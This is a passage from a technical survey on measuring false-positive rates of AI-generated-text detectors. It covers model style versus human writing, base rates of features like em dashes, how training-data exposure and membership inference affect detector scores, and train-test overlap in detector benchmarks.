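The program that runs a model can also alter its probabilities before choosing a token. A setting called temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three possible words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most likely word appears more often than it did in the training text. Another setting, top-p, drops the least likely words. Applied to the original probabilities, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third word and raises the other two to about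 67% and 33%.

These settings do not explain the whole difference. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) ran seven instruction-tuned models with temperature and top-p both set to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. They compared the output with human conversations, academic papers, instructions, stories and news from before ChatGPT's release. They also measured how much two samples of human text usually differ. Even allowing for this variation, all seven models differed from the human writers.

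Altering the probabilities can even make text more like human writing. Bevendorff and colleagues cite research in which top-p sampling brought the distribution of words closer to that of human text. A base model gives a little probability to many absurd continuations, and some of them will appear in a long text unless the program removes them.

### Newer models

The difference persists in current models, although its form has changed. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Compared with human writing, all nine used rare word combinations more often and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally describe living things, as in "this asymmetry bites." The comparison is loose for chat, where the human sample was film and television subtitles, but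 closer for essays, because the models and the students wrote on the same assignments.

In the Olmo family, differences from human writing grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the model trained for reasoning. Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers but not clarity, so models learn to compress their writing. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences and penalized it for length. Without a constraint keeping it close to its original behaviour, the model omitted the optional word "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, whereas people include or omit it depending on the context.

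The difference can also shrink. Claude Opus 5.5 used the features linked to reading difficulty less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that models trained further on human social media posts became much harder to tell from people. Training on human writing can therefore remove much of the difference if it comes last and uses the right genre.

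Results are mixed on whether models write with less variety than people. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that human news stayed equally varied in grammar and vocabulary over time, while instruction-tuned models were less varied than both people and earlier base models. Bevendorff and colleagues used a different measure of vocabulary and found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 were more varied than human writers. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) concludes that there is no single "AI language," since each model departs from human style in its own way. One model's overuse of a word is therefore weak evidence that another model overuses it.

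### People who write like models

Some people had writing habits now associated with AI long before ChatGPT. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026) describes being told that his writing sounds like AI because of his dashes, which he learned to use from William Zinsser's guide *On Writing Well*.

The contrast "not X, but Y" is much older. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted it and close variants in human texts and in the output of three Claude models:

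| Genre | Human uses per 10,000 words | Model uses per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argument (human text: Mill's *On Liberty*) | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches (human texts include Lincoln's) | 14.9 | 33.5 |

The samples are small, and none of the differences would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested. But Mill used the construction about seven times as often as the journalists, so an investigator who compared an argumentative essay with a news baseline could easily mistake a normal rate for a sign of AI.

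Formal writers share broader traits with chatbots. GPT-4o overuses nouns made from verbs, which are also common in academic prose. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* reports that contractions, first-person pronouns and words such as "well" and "anyway", all of which experts use less, helped distinguish student reports written before language models from expert and machine writing. A detector that learned human style from student reports might therefore misclassify a student's work as AI-generated if the student writes more like an expert.

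People writing in a second language probably face a different problem. Alex Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, describes a study in which ChatGPT's essays had a more varied vocabulary, more nouns made from verbs and far fewer errors than essays by learners of English. By those measures, learners do not resemble the model. However, a writer with a small vocabulary tends to choose common words, which lowers a text's perplexity and can lead a zero-shot detector to classify it as machine-written. Bevendorff and colleagues also cite evidence that trained detectors are less accurate on learners' texts.

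Regional differences may also matter. An article from McGill University reports a journalist's suggestion that chatbots picked up "delve" from workers in Africa, where the word is reportedly more common. If so, a baseline of American essays would make some African writers' work look AI-generated. Juzek and Ward's experiment cannot test this suggestion because they removed "delve" and other notorious words from the abstracts.

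### What a known human rate allows

The em dash has the best-documented history of any supposed sign of AI. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, searched for it in the Discussion sections of 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a health sciences server. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, examined essays from popular newsletters. Their results, with those of Bestvater and colleagues for the web, were:

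| Writing | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| medRxiv Discussions with at least one em dash | 4.23% (before ChatGPT) | 20.3% (2025) |
| Congressional press releases with at least one unspaced dash | About 13% (2021–2023) | 24.8% (2025) |
| Newsletter essays, dashes per 1,000 words | About 1 (before ChatGPT) | Nearly 5 (2026) |
| Web pages, dashes per 1,000 words | 0.6 (January 2023) | 1.1 (January 2026) |

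Researchers must take these rates from copies that preserve the author's punctuation. Czuma first tried PubMed and found no em dashes. He later found that the database preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts, so a baseline built from it would make it look as if medical researchers never used the dash.

A known human rate limits how much a feature can prove, even if nobody knows the machine rate. The multiplier on the odds, which is the machine rate divided by the human rate, is largest when the machine rate is 100%:

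multiplier ≤ 1 ÷ human rate

One dash could multiply the odds that a text is AI-generated by at most about 24 for a medRxiv Discussion (1 ÷ 0.0423) and about 8 for a congressional press release (1 ÷ 0.13). For the word "these," which would appear in about 33% of PubMed abstracts without language models, the limit is 3.

The actual multiplier is lower, because models don't put a dash in every text. Suppose that models had edited half of the medRxiv Discussions in 2025 and that the other half still had dashes at the old rate. The rate in the edited half would then be:

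(20.3% − 0.5 × 4.23%) ÷ 0.5 = 36.4%

Finding a dash would multiply the odds of machine editing by 36.4 ÷ 4.23, or 8.6. If models had edited 80% of the Discussions, the multiplier would be 5.7. If a preprint had a 10% chance of machine editing based on other evidence, finding a dash would raise that chance to between 39% and 49%. Czuma describes the dash as a sign of change across many papers, not as a test for any one paper.

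The multiplier also applies only if the author is typical of the baseline. For someone who already used dashes in half of their papers before 2023, a dash in a new paper is no evidence of AI.

Combining several features helps only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose three features each appear in 10% of human texts and 50% of machine texts. Finding one multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by 5, and finding all three multiplies them by 125 if the features are independent. But if the features always appear together in both human and machine texts, finding all three still multiplies the odds by only 5. Dense noun phrases, participial clauses and words such as "underscore" are all common in formal prose, so an investigator should measure how often they occur together in the baseline instead of multiplying their separate rates.

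## Checking whether a language model was trained on the reference text

A zero-shot detector can flag a securely dated human text as machine-written if its scoring model was trained on that text, because training lowers the text's perplexity. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, lists this as a limitation because the scoring models may have been trained on some of its human sources, such as Wikipedia.

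The scoring model was probably trained on much of the pre-2023 baseline, but the new writing being judged often dates from after the model's training cut-off. The false-positive rate measured on the baseline may therefore be too high for new writing, which would make the estimated prevalence of machine text too low. The size of this error depends on how much the model raises the probability it assigns to a text after being trained on it.

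### Perplexity before and after training

In this invented example, a detector flags any text with a perplexity below 8:

| The scoring model's contact with the text | Average loss per token | Perplexity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw it | 2.5 | 12.2 | No |
| Saw it once | 2.4 | 11.0 | No |
| Memorised it | 0.5 | 1.6 | Yes |

Training on the text once makes little difference here. A drop of 0.1 in the average loss divides the perplexity by about 1.1, which changes the verdict only for texts whose perplexity would otherwise be between 8 and 8.8. If 1% of human texts fell in that range, exposure would add one percentage point to the false-positive rate. That increase is small for some purposes, but it is a hundred times the 0.01% false-positive rate at which Hans and colleagues test detectors.

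A language model can give a text low perplexity even if it has memorised only part of it. If the loss is 0.5 on memorised passages and 2.5 on the rest, the perplexity falls below 8 once the memorised passages make up about 21% of the text. A court opinion that quotes the US Constitution at length could reach that share, and so could a short web page that ends with a standard software licence.

### One statistic for two tasks

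Membership inference, which tests whether a model trained on a given text, uses the same signal as zero-shot detection. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealised conditions the same ratio is the best statistic for both tasks:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) ÷ P_Q(x)

P_M(x) is the probability that the model M assigns to the text x, and P_Q(x) is the probability of x in human writing as a whole. Dividing P_M(x) by P_Q(x) corrects for texts that anyone might produce. For example, a model assigns a high probability to "Thank you for your email", but people also write it often, so the ratio is not unusually high.

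For detection, the proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics from 1933. The text x came either from human writing, which produces it with probability P_Q(x), or from the model, which produces it with probability P_M(x). By the lemma, if both probabilities are known, setting a threshold on their ratio, Λ(x), catches at least as much machine text as any other test with the same false-positive rate.

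For membership inference, the choice is between two training sets of N texts. One contains N random samples of human writing, and the other contains N − 1 random samples plus the text x. Koike and colleagues assume a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training set perfectly. Such a model assigns x a probability equal to x's share of the training set, so P_M(x) = K ÷ N, where K is the number of copies. They show that K then carries all the evidence about which training set the model had. Writing q for P_Q(x), the number of copies follows one of two distributions:

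K without the added copy: Binomial(N, q)

K with the added copy: 1 + Binomial(N − 1, q)

The probability of finding exactly k copies in the second case, divided by its probability in the first, simplifies to:

k ÷ (N × q) = P_M(x) ÷ P_Q(x)

This is again Λ(x). Suppose a training set has a million texts and x makes up one in a million human texts, so chance alone would supply one copy on average. If the model gives x a probability of three in a million, the training set must hold three copies. Three copies are three times as likely if someone added a copy of x as if nobody did.

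A high ratio alone therefore cannot distinguish a text the model generated from one it was trained on. However, real models are far from the idealised one, which only reproduces the proportions in its training set and so would give zero probability to every new text. Real models usually train on their data about once and learn general patterns from it. Koike and colleagues accept that other statistics may work better for membership inference in practice.

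The theorem also shows that no test can improve on guessing by more than √(D ÷ 8), where D is the average amount by which the model's total loss on a human text exceeds the lowest possible loss. This limit is rarely useful for long texts, because it no longer rules anything out once D reaches 2, an excess of only 0.004 per token in a 500-token text.

Nobody knows P_Q(x) either, so practical methods replace it with something they can compute. Some use the text's probability under a second language model, or its size after compression. Binoculars uses cross-perplexity. DetectGPT and a membership test called the neighbourhood attack both average the probabilities of slightly altered versions of the text. They have the same formula, although DetectGPT is used to detect machine writing and the neighbourhood attack is used to detect training data.

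### The same methods on both tasks

Koike and colleagues tested 15 methods on both membership inference and machine-text detection. For membership inference, they used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The methods had to separate texts in the Pile's training portion from texts in its held-out test portion. For detection, the methods had to separate human from machine text in eight genres, using probabilities from the models that had generated the machine text.

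Koike and colleagues ranked the methods by AUC on both membership inference and machine-text detection. For membership inference, AUC is the probability that a method scores a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random held-out text. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.66, and it rose to 0.78 among the ten methods that did best at membership inference. Binoculars had the highest average on both tasks, although its designers built it only to detect machine text.

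The correlation is between the methods' rankings on the two tasks, so a method can rank first for membership inference and still identify little training data. Koike and colleagues stress that their theorem does not predict how accurate any method will be. One method, which divides a text's loss by its compressed size, ranked 10th for membership inference but 14th for detection. Machine text has both a lower loss and a smaller compressed size, so the division removes most of the difference between machine and human text.

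The overlap also causes membership tests to mistake new machine-written text for training data. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) measured how well these tests separate a model's training texts from texts it had never seen. The AUC was about 0.6 to 0.8 when the unseen texts were human-written, but often fell below 0.5, the level of chance, when they were machine-written. In one case it was 0.024, which means the test rated the machine-written text as the more likely training data in almost every comparison.

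### Famous texts

Famous texts show the effect of exposure most clearly, because copies of them appear all over the web. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 texts that a model might have memorised. The detector flags scores below about 0.90, and human texts average around 1. Seven of the results were:

| Text | Perplexity | Binoculars score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 2.0 | 0.76 | Yes |
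| "I have a dream" speech | 2.7 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 10.9 | 0.85 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 3.1 | 0.92 | No |
| Passage from a *Harry Potter* book | 13.4 | 0.97 | No |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 15.2 | 0.99 | No |
| "To Fall in Love With You", an unreleased Bob Dylan song | 27.0 | 1.01 | No |

Binoculars also rated the other four texts as human. The two Dylan songs are the closest to a controlled comparison, because they have the same writer but one is far more famous. The famous song has a much lower perplexity, as expected if the model saw it more often in training, but Binoculars did not flag it. Its cross-perplexity is also low, so dividing perplexity by cross-perplexity, which corrects for an odd topic, can also cancel some of the effect of memorisation. The division did not cancel enough of that effect to keep Binoculars from flagging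 the Constitution and the speech.

Exposure explains the *Cosmos* passage less convincingly, because its perplexity of 10.9 is far too high for a text that the model could recite. Polished prose can be predictable even when it is new to the model. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that 74% to 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had a lower perplexity than the median professionally written text of the same length. A detector that relies on predictability will therefore tend to flag the most polished human writers. To attribute a false positive to exposure, a researcher has to compare the text with equally polished writing that the model has not seen.

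A model can complete a text word for word even if its training data contained no exact copy of that text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took sequences for which a small open model, given 25 tokens, could produce the next 25 exactly. It removed all exact copies of 1,000 such sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Many of the completable texts were software licences, which come in many slightly different versions. Deleting exact copies of a reference text from a training set therefore may not return the text's perplexity to normal.

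Hans and colleagues do not regard flags on memorised text as simple errors, because a language model could well have produced the same words. They consider such flags acceptable for finding plagiarism, but a problem for anyone removing machine text from a training corpus. Researchers should leave famous texts out of a baseline, because flags on them are also a problem for measuring false positives: nobody needs to check whether a machine wrote a text like the Constitution.

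### Texts that a model has seen about once

Few documents are as famous as the Constitution. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested how much of a trace ordinary training texts leave. They applied five membership tests to Pythia models and compared excerpts of up to 200 words from the Pile's training and test portions. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters and trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents:

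| Source | AUC using loss alone | AUC of the best of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.555 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.565 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the tests did only slightly better than chance on everything except code. Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to developers training language models on a huge amount of text, with about one pass through it. In a separate set of models that had made several passes through the same data, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the AUC.

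The other cause is that held-out text is not entirely new to the model. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia and arXiv texts also appeared in the training data, in stock phrases, quotations and similar documents. When Duan and colleagues kept only the held-out Wikipedia texts with at most 20% overlap, the AUC for loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666. They warn that this filter also selects texts that differ from the training data in other ways, so the higher AUC partly reflects those differences.

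These results suggest that exposure has a small effect on the perplexity of an ordinary document. Duan and colleagues did not measure false positives, but we can roughly estimate the effect on them by assuming that the losses of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.516 then means that exposure lowers the average loss by about 0.06 standard deviations, so a detector that flags 1% of unseen human texts would flag about 1.2% of seen ones.

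### Detectors' scores on seen and unseen text

The closest thing to a direct measurement is in the appendix of Koike and colleagues, who ran actual detectors on the same kind of comparison. They used Pythia models that had trained on the original Pile, duplicates included. The last column below applies the bell-curve conversion to their results for Wikipedia and the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Score | AUC for seen against unseen text | Estimated false-positive rate on seen text, if 1% on unseen |
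|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.565 | 1.8% |
| Binoculars | 0.606 | 2.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, a faster version of DetectGPT | 0.629 | 3.1% |

An AUC of 0.606 is poor for proving that a model trained on a text, but the score difference behind it is more serious as a source of error in a baseline. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a researcher who tested Binoculars on these Wikipedia articles would overestimate its false-positive rate on new text by a factor of about 2.6. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, where 9.9% were flagged and the sensitivity was 90%, using a false-positive rate of 2.6% instead of the correct 1% would lower the estimated prevalence from 10% to 8.4%.

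Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were more sensitive to exposure than loss alone. Loss varies greatly between texts because some topics are harder to predict than others. The theorem suggests that these detectors are more sensitive because they remove much of that variation, which makes a small drop caused by exposure larger relative to what remains. A researcher who switches from raw perplexity to a better zero-shot detector may therefore make this problem worse.

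Model size also matters. Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.517 with the smallest Pythia model in the comparison (160 million parameters), equivalent to a rise from 1% to about 1.2%. Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUC of about 0.56 with the largest model on general web pages and biomedical papers, equivalent to a rise from 1% to about 1.8%.

These conversions are approximate because real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes where detectors set their thresholds. A few heavily memorised texts could produce many of the extra flags. The standard version of Binoculars also uses a pair of Falcon models instead of Pythia. Researchers could settle how many texts are flagged by counting them directly at a fixed threshold, using the same data.

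### When the date gives the answer away

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers have often compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with later texts, which the model cannot have trained on. However, language changes over time, so the two groups can be distinguishable even if training on the earlier texts had no effect.

Duan and colleagues showed this by replacing the held-out Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for loss and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the best test. The model and the training texts were the same, but the new articles were less like the training data. Only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences appeared in it, compared with 39.3% for the original held-out texts. By the same rough conversion, an AUC of 0.680 would suggest that exposure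 raises a false-positive rate from 1% to 4.8%, while the comparison without a date difference suggests a rise to 1.2%.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and removed the model altogether. They built "blind" tests, which look only at the text, and applied them to eight published benchmarks for membership inference. The blind tests beat the best reported result on all eight. On four of them, the results were:

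| Benchmark | False-positive rate | Training texts found by the best published test | Training texts found by a blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events, before 2017 against after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

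One simple blind test on the Wikipedia benchmark checked whether the latest date mentioned in a passage was before 2023. It found 52.3% of the training texts, more than the published test found with access to the model. Another blind test, a classifier based on word counts, found 94.7%. For the arXiv papers in the second row, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was in the training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

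Even papers written a month apart differed in vocabulary. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template for a conference with a March deadline. Differences in how texts are collected can cause the same problem. The Gutenberg benchmark failed because its creators had collected the training and comparison books in slightly different ways.

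Detector studies can also confuse the effect of training on the reference text with the effect of newer subject matter. Suppose a zero-shot detector flags 3% of news articles from 2019 and 1% of verified human articles from 2026. The scoring model may have been trained on the older articles. The people and events of 2026 may also be missing from its training data, which would make the newer articles harder to predict and therefore less likely to be flagged. Either explanation could account for the difference, and the two rates alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

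Lawyers face a harder version of this problem when they try to prove that a company trained a model on their client's work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no membership test can prove this for a commercial model, because nobody can calculate the test's false-positive rate. Calculating it would require knowing how the same model would have responded to the text if it had not been trained on it, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out.

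Comparing an author's published article with their unpublished drafts does not reliably show whether a model was trained on the article, even though the two match in date and style. Reviews, summaries and quotations of the article may enter the training data even if the article does not, and the model will then predict its wording more easily than that of the drafts.

### Matching texts on date and wording

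*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes most of these clues. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training data, so the researchers could check which texts the models had seen. They chose unseen texts from nine sources, then discarded any text with 20% or more of its 13-grams (runs of 13 tokens) in the training data. The remaining texts had an average overlap of 5.3%.

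Shi and colleagues then searched for a set of training texts that matched the unseen ones in number, length and word frequencies, and in date where available. Three sources had gone through a quality filter before training, which could have made the training texts better than the unseen ones. For these sources, they compared unseen texts that had narrowly failed the filter with training texts that had narrowly passed it. As a final check, they trained a blind classifier on word counts. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every source, which is close to chance, so word counts alone no longer distinguished the training texts from the unseen ones.

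On these matched texts, the best of 15 membership tests that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. The results varied greatly by source. The table gives averages for the tests that worked reasonably well overall:

| Source | Copies of each text in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| General web pages | 9.0 | 0.62 |
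| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems used in later training (CoT-GSM8K) | 1.3 | 0.90 |

The academic papers are the most relevant to a dated baseline because they date from around December 2022. The tests could not distinguish papers in the models' training data from papers outside it. Each group had only 268 papers, so an AUC of 0.55 is still possible. The low-overlap filter should have made the task easier, as it did for Duan and colleagues, so the result is stronger evidence that the effect on papers is small.

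The number of copies explains only part of the pattern. General web pages appeared nine times each in the training data but were much harder to identify than mathematics problems that appeared about once. Shi and colleagues conclude that the type of text matters more, and that problem sets written for training or testing are unusually easy to identify. Few baselines contain such material, but the result shows that a low number of copies doesn't guarantee a small effect.

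Shi and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark without the matching. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, and some fell. For web pages about mathematics, the AUC of plain perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of the test based on compressed size fell by 0.31. A researcher therefore can't correct a mismatched comparison by assuming it always exaggerates exposure.

### A cleaner test

None of these studies counts how many more human texts a detector flags because of exposure. A study that did so would need an open model with known training data, and would proceed as follows:

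1. Take human texts of one kind and period, such as news articles from 2019, and assign them at random to two groups.
2. Train the model on one group and keep the other out of its training data.
3. Set the detector's threshold using other human texts that the model has not seen.
4. Compare the shares of the two groups that the detector flags.

Random assignment means that date, topic and polish differ between the groups only by chance. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) shows how to vary the number of copies in such a design. The paper takes excerpts from Project Gutenberg books and removes those that a model not trained on that collection already seemed to have memorised. It divides the rest into 12 groups of 2,810 with similar perplexities, and includes the groups in the training data between 1 and 128 times. The paper studies memorisation, but running a zero-shot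 detector on the same groups would show how the false-positive rate rises with the number of copies.

Smaller effects require larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.6%, a study needs about 1,100 texts in each group, so groups of 2,810 would be ample. The same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.16%, the unrounded estimate for text seen about once, would require about 65,000 texts in each group.

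Researchers who can't train a model can use one that is older than their texts. The Pile's copies of Wikipedia and arXiv end in 2020, so a Pythia model cannot have trained on an article first written in 2021, which would also predate ChatGPT. Direct exposure to the texts therefore can't affect the false-positive rate. However, the rate applies only to a detector that uses the old model, and that detector may be worse at recognizing current machine text.

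Publishers can use random markers to check later whether a model has trained on a new collection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. If a model assigns an article's number a higher probability than almost all other random nine-digit numbers, it has probably trained on the article. The false-positive rate is easy to calculate because the publisher chose the number at random. If the model never saw the article's number, that number has at most a 0.1% chance of ranking first among 1,000 equally likely candidates. This method helps with future releases of old text, but not with pages that crawlers have already copied without a marker.

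### Archives that were never public

The simplest way to avoid text that a model was trained on is to use old writing that never appeared on the web. Universities hold application essays and exam papers, and journals and conferences hold confidential reviews. Their records usually show each text's submission date.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. False-positive rates were very low when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the label "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted. These older essays are a useful reference sample because they come from the same institution and serve the same purpose as the essays being judged. However, some applicants may have posted their essays online, so even a private archive may contain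 text that has been public.

Peer reviews are less likely to have leaked into training data. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used reviews to test whether models can name an anonymous author. They had access to 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that never published them. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference, carried out all the experiments on them himself, so the rest of the team never saw the reviews. The team did not use the reviews to measure false positives, but the reviews would suit that purpose well because they are from 2020, people wrote them for a specific professional task, and no model should have trained on them.

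In the experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct reviewer for 55% of the reviews, without a list of candidates or web access. It was correct for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown. A model can therefore learn a reviewer's style and interests from published work without being trained on their private reviews. It is unknown whether this also lowers the reviews' perplexity enough to cause false positives. Researchers could test this by comparing a detector's scores for reviews by well-known and little-known reviewers at the same conference, although well-known reviewers may also write more polished reviews, which could affect the scores.

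An unpublished archive is better for measuring a false-positive rate than for measuring the effect of exposure. If a detector flagged 1% of the ICML reviews and 2% of public reviews from another conference, the difference might come from the public reviews' exposure or from the conferences' different forms and instructions. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would have to train a model on a random half of the private reviews.

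Prompted detectors need a separate check because exposure could affect them in the opposite way. A general-purpose model may label an old essay human because its training data identified the author, which would make the measured false-positive rate too low. Desai and colleagues checked for this by testing recent models on 200 stories published after the models' training cut-offs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. The results for news were less clear. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 older human texts (0.01%) as AI-generated, but 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram had labelled human. Exposure to the older texts could explain part of the gap, but AI may also have written some of the newer articles.

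A prompted detector can also use dates in the text as clues. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, a date was used as evidence that the text was written before language models. This reasoning fails when a chatbot has rewritten an older text and kept its dates. On texts with human ideas and machine-written prose, Opus 5.5 classified the prose correctly 80.3% of the time overall, but only 35.4% of the time when it relied on this reasoning.

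Desai and colleagues then changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 and two other leading models changed their verdicts no more often than they did when given the original prompt again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, was more easily misled, changing its verdict on who had originated the ideas from human to AI for 29 documents. Researchers who test a prompted detector on a dated baseline can easily repeat this check, and should do so before treating a low false-positive rate as evidence about new writing.

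The people who wrote the texts in a private archive did not agree to publication, so researchers may be able to release only totals, as Desai and colleagues did, and outsiders can't check individual cases. Using a commercial detector also means sending the texts to the company that runs it. Unless that company agrees not to train on them, the archive may no longer be unseen when the next study uses it.

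## Keeping reference text out of a detector's training and test data

Detector companies and the researchers who test their products need large amounts of human text from before ChatGPT, and they tend to take it from the same public collections. A detector may therefore be tested on text it was trained on, which makes its measured false-positive rate lower than its rate on writing outside its training data.

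Suppose a detector flags 1% of new human texts but only 0.1% of the human texts it trained on, and 60% of a baseline was in its training data. The measured false-positive rate is then:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%

For a large collection, the resulting error in estimated prevalence is small. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, it would raise the estimate from 10% to 10.5%. But the detector would wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 human documents, more than twice the 41 expected from the test results.

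### How developers build a trained detector

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs built an early version of its detector. The company collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews, 7 million examples from books and 3 million scientific papers. It set 4 million of the documents aside for testing.

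They then had language models write mirrors of some of the others. For a review, the prompt gave the original's star rating, business name and length. For an essay, they asked a model to suggest a title for the human essay, then asked for a new essay with that title and the original's length. Some prompts also included the original's opening sentences, which pushed the model towards the author's style. *DAMAGE* (2025) uses the same kinds of prompts to build a detector for AI text that other software has disguised.

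The classifier is a neural network that learns to separate the originals from the mirrors. Adding random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per type of writing. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of the human documents, made mirrors of the ones it wrongly flagged, and retrained it with the flagged documents and their mirrors added. Repeating this reduced the false-positive rate on the held-out documents from 2.29% to 0.02%.

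This procedure makes overlap harder to define. The classifier trains on only a small part of the collection, but the developers search all of it, except the held-out part, for mistakes to correct. The searched documents left out of training are therefore mostly ones the classifier already gets right. An outside researcher who used them as a baseline would underestimate the classifier's error rate, even though the classifier had never trained on them.

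The company's later detectors are also neural networks trained on many kinds of text, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026). *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041% for the newest generation, or about one human text in 24,000. An outsider would need about 73,000 human texts with no flags to confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, and none should come from the company's training collection.

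### Test texts from familiar sources

A detector can do better on a collection if it has trained on other text from that collection, even when none of the test text was in its training set. Emi and Spero trained one version of their detector without any email, then tested it on the Enron collection, emails from executives at a collapsed American energy company. The false-positive rate was 0.8%, or 40 times the average for held-out text of the kinds used in training. Another table in their report gives 0.00% for held-out email, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They then trained the detector on all but 1,000 of the Enron emails, and it made no errors on those 1,000.

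The second result shows that the detector works on Enron email. It is weaker evidence about email in general, because colleagues write about the same business and often quote each other's messages. A random split can put a message in the training set and a reply that quotes it in the test set.

The same emails appear in MIRAGE, a benchmark introduced in *DetectAnyLLM* (2025). MIRAGE takes most of its human text from datasets built before 2021 to keep machine text out. That makes human authorship more certain, but testing the retrained Pangram version on MIRAGE's emails would mostly reuse text from Pangram's training data. An early cut-off date does not prevent overlap with a detector's training data, and may increase it, because developers have had longer to collect the text.

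Benchmarks that contain many versions of each document need special care. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, started with 14,971 human documents and gave the title of each one to 11 language models. With different settings, this produced 34 machine texts per human document. They also made 11 altered copies of every text, for example by adding misspellings or changing the spacing. Each human document therefore accounts for 420 texts in the benchmark:

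(1 + 34) × 12 = 420

If a developer assigned these texts to training and test sets at random, almost every test text would have a closely related text in the training set. Assigning each whole document and all its versions to the same set avoids this.

Dugan and colleagues rank detectors that trained on RAID separately from those that did not, and they withhold the labels for 10% of the data. The separate ranking depends on developers reporting their training data accurately. Withholding labels also can't prevent all overlap, because the human texts come from public sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and a developer may have collected the same pages independently.

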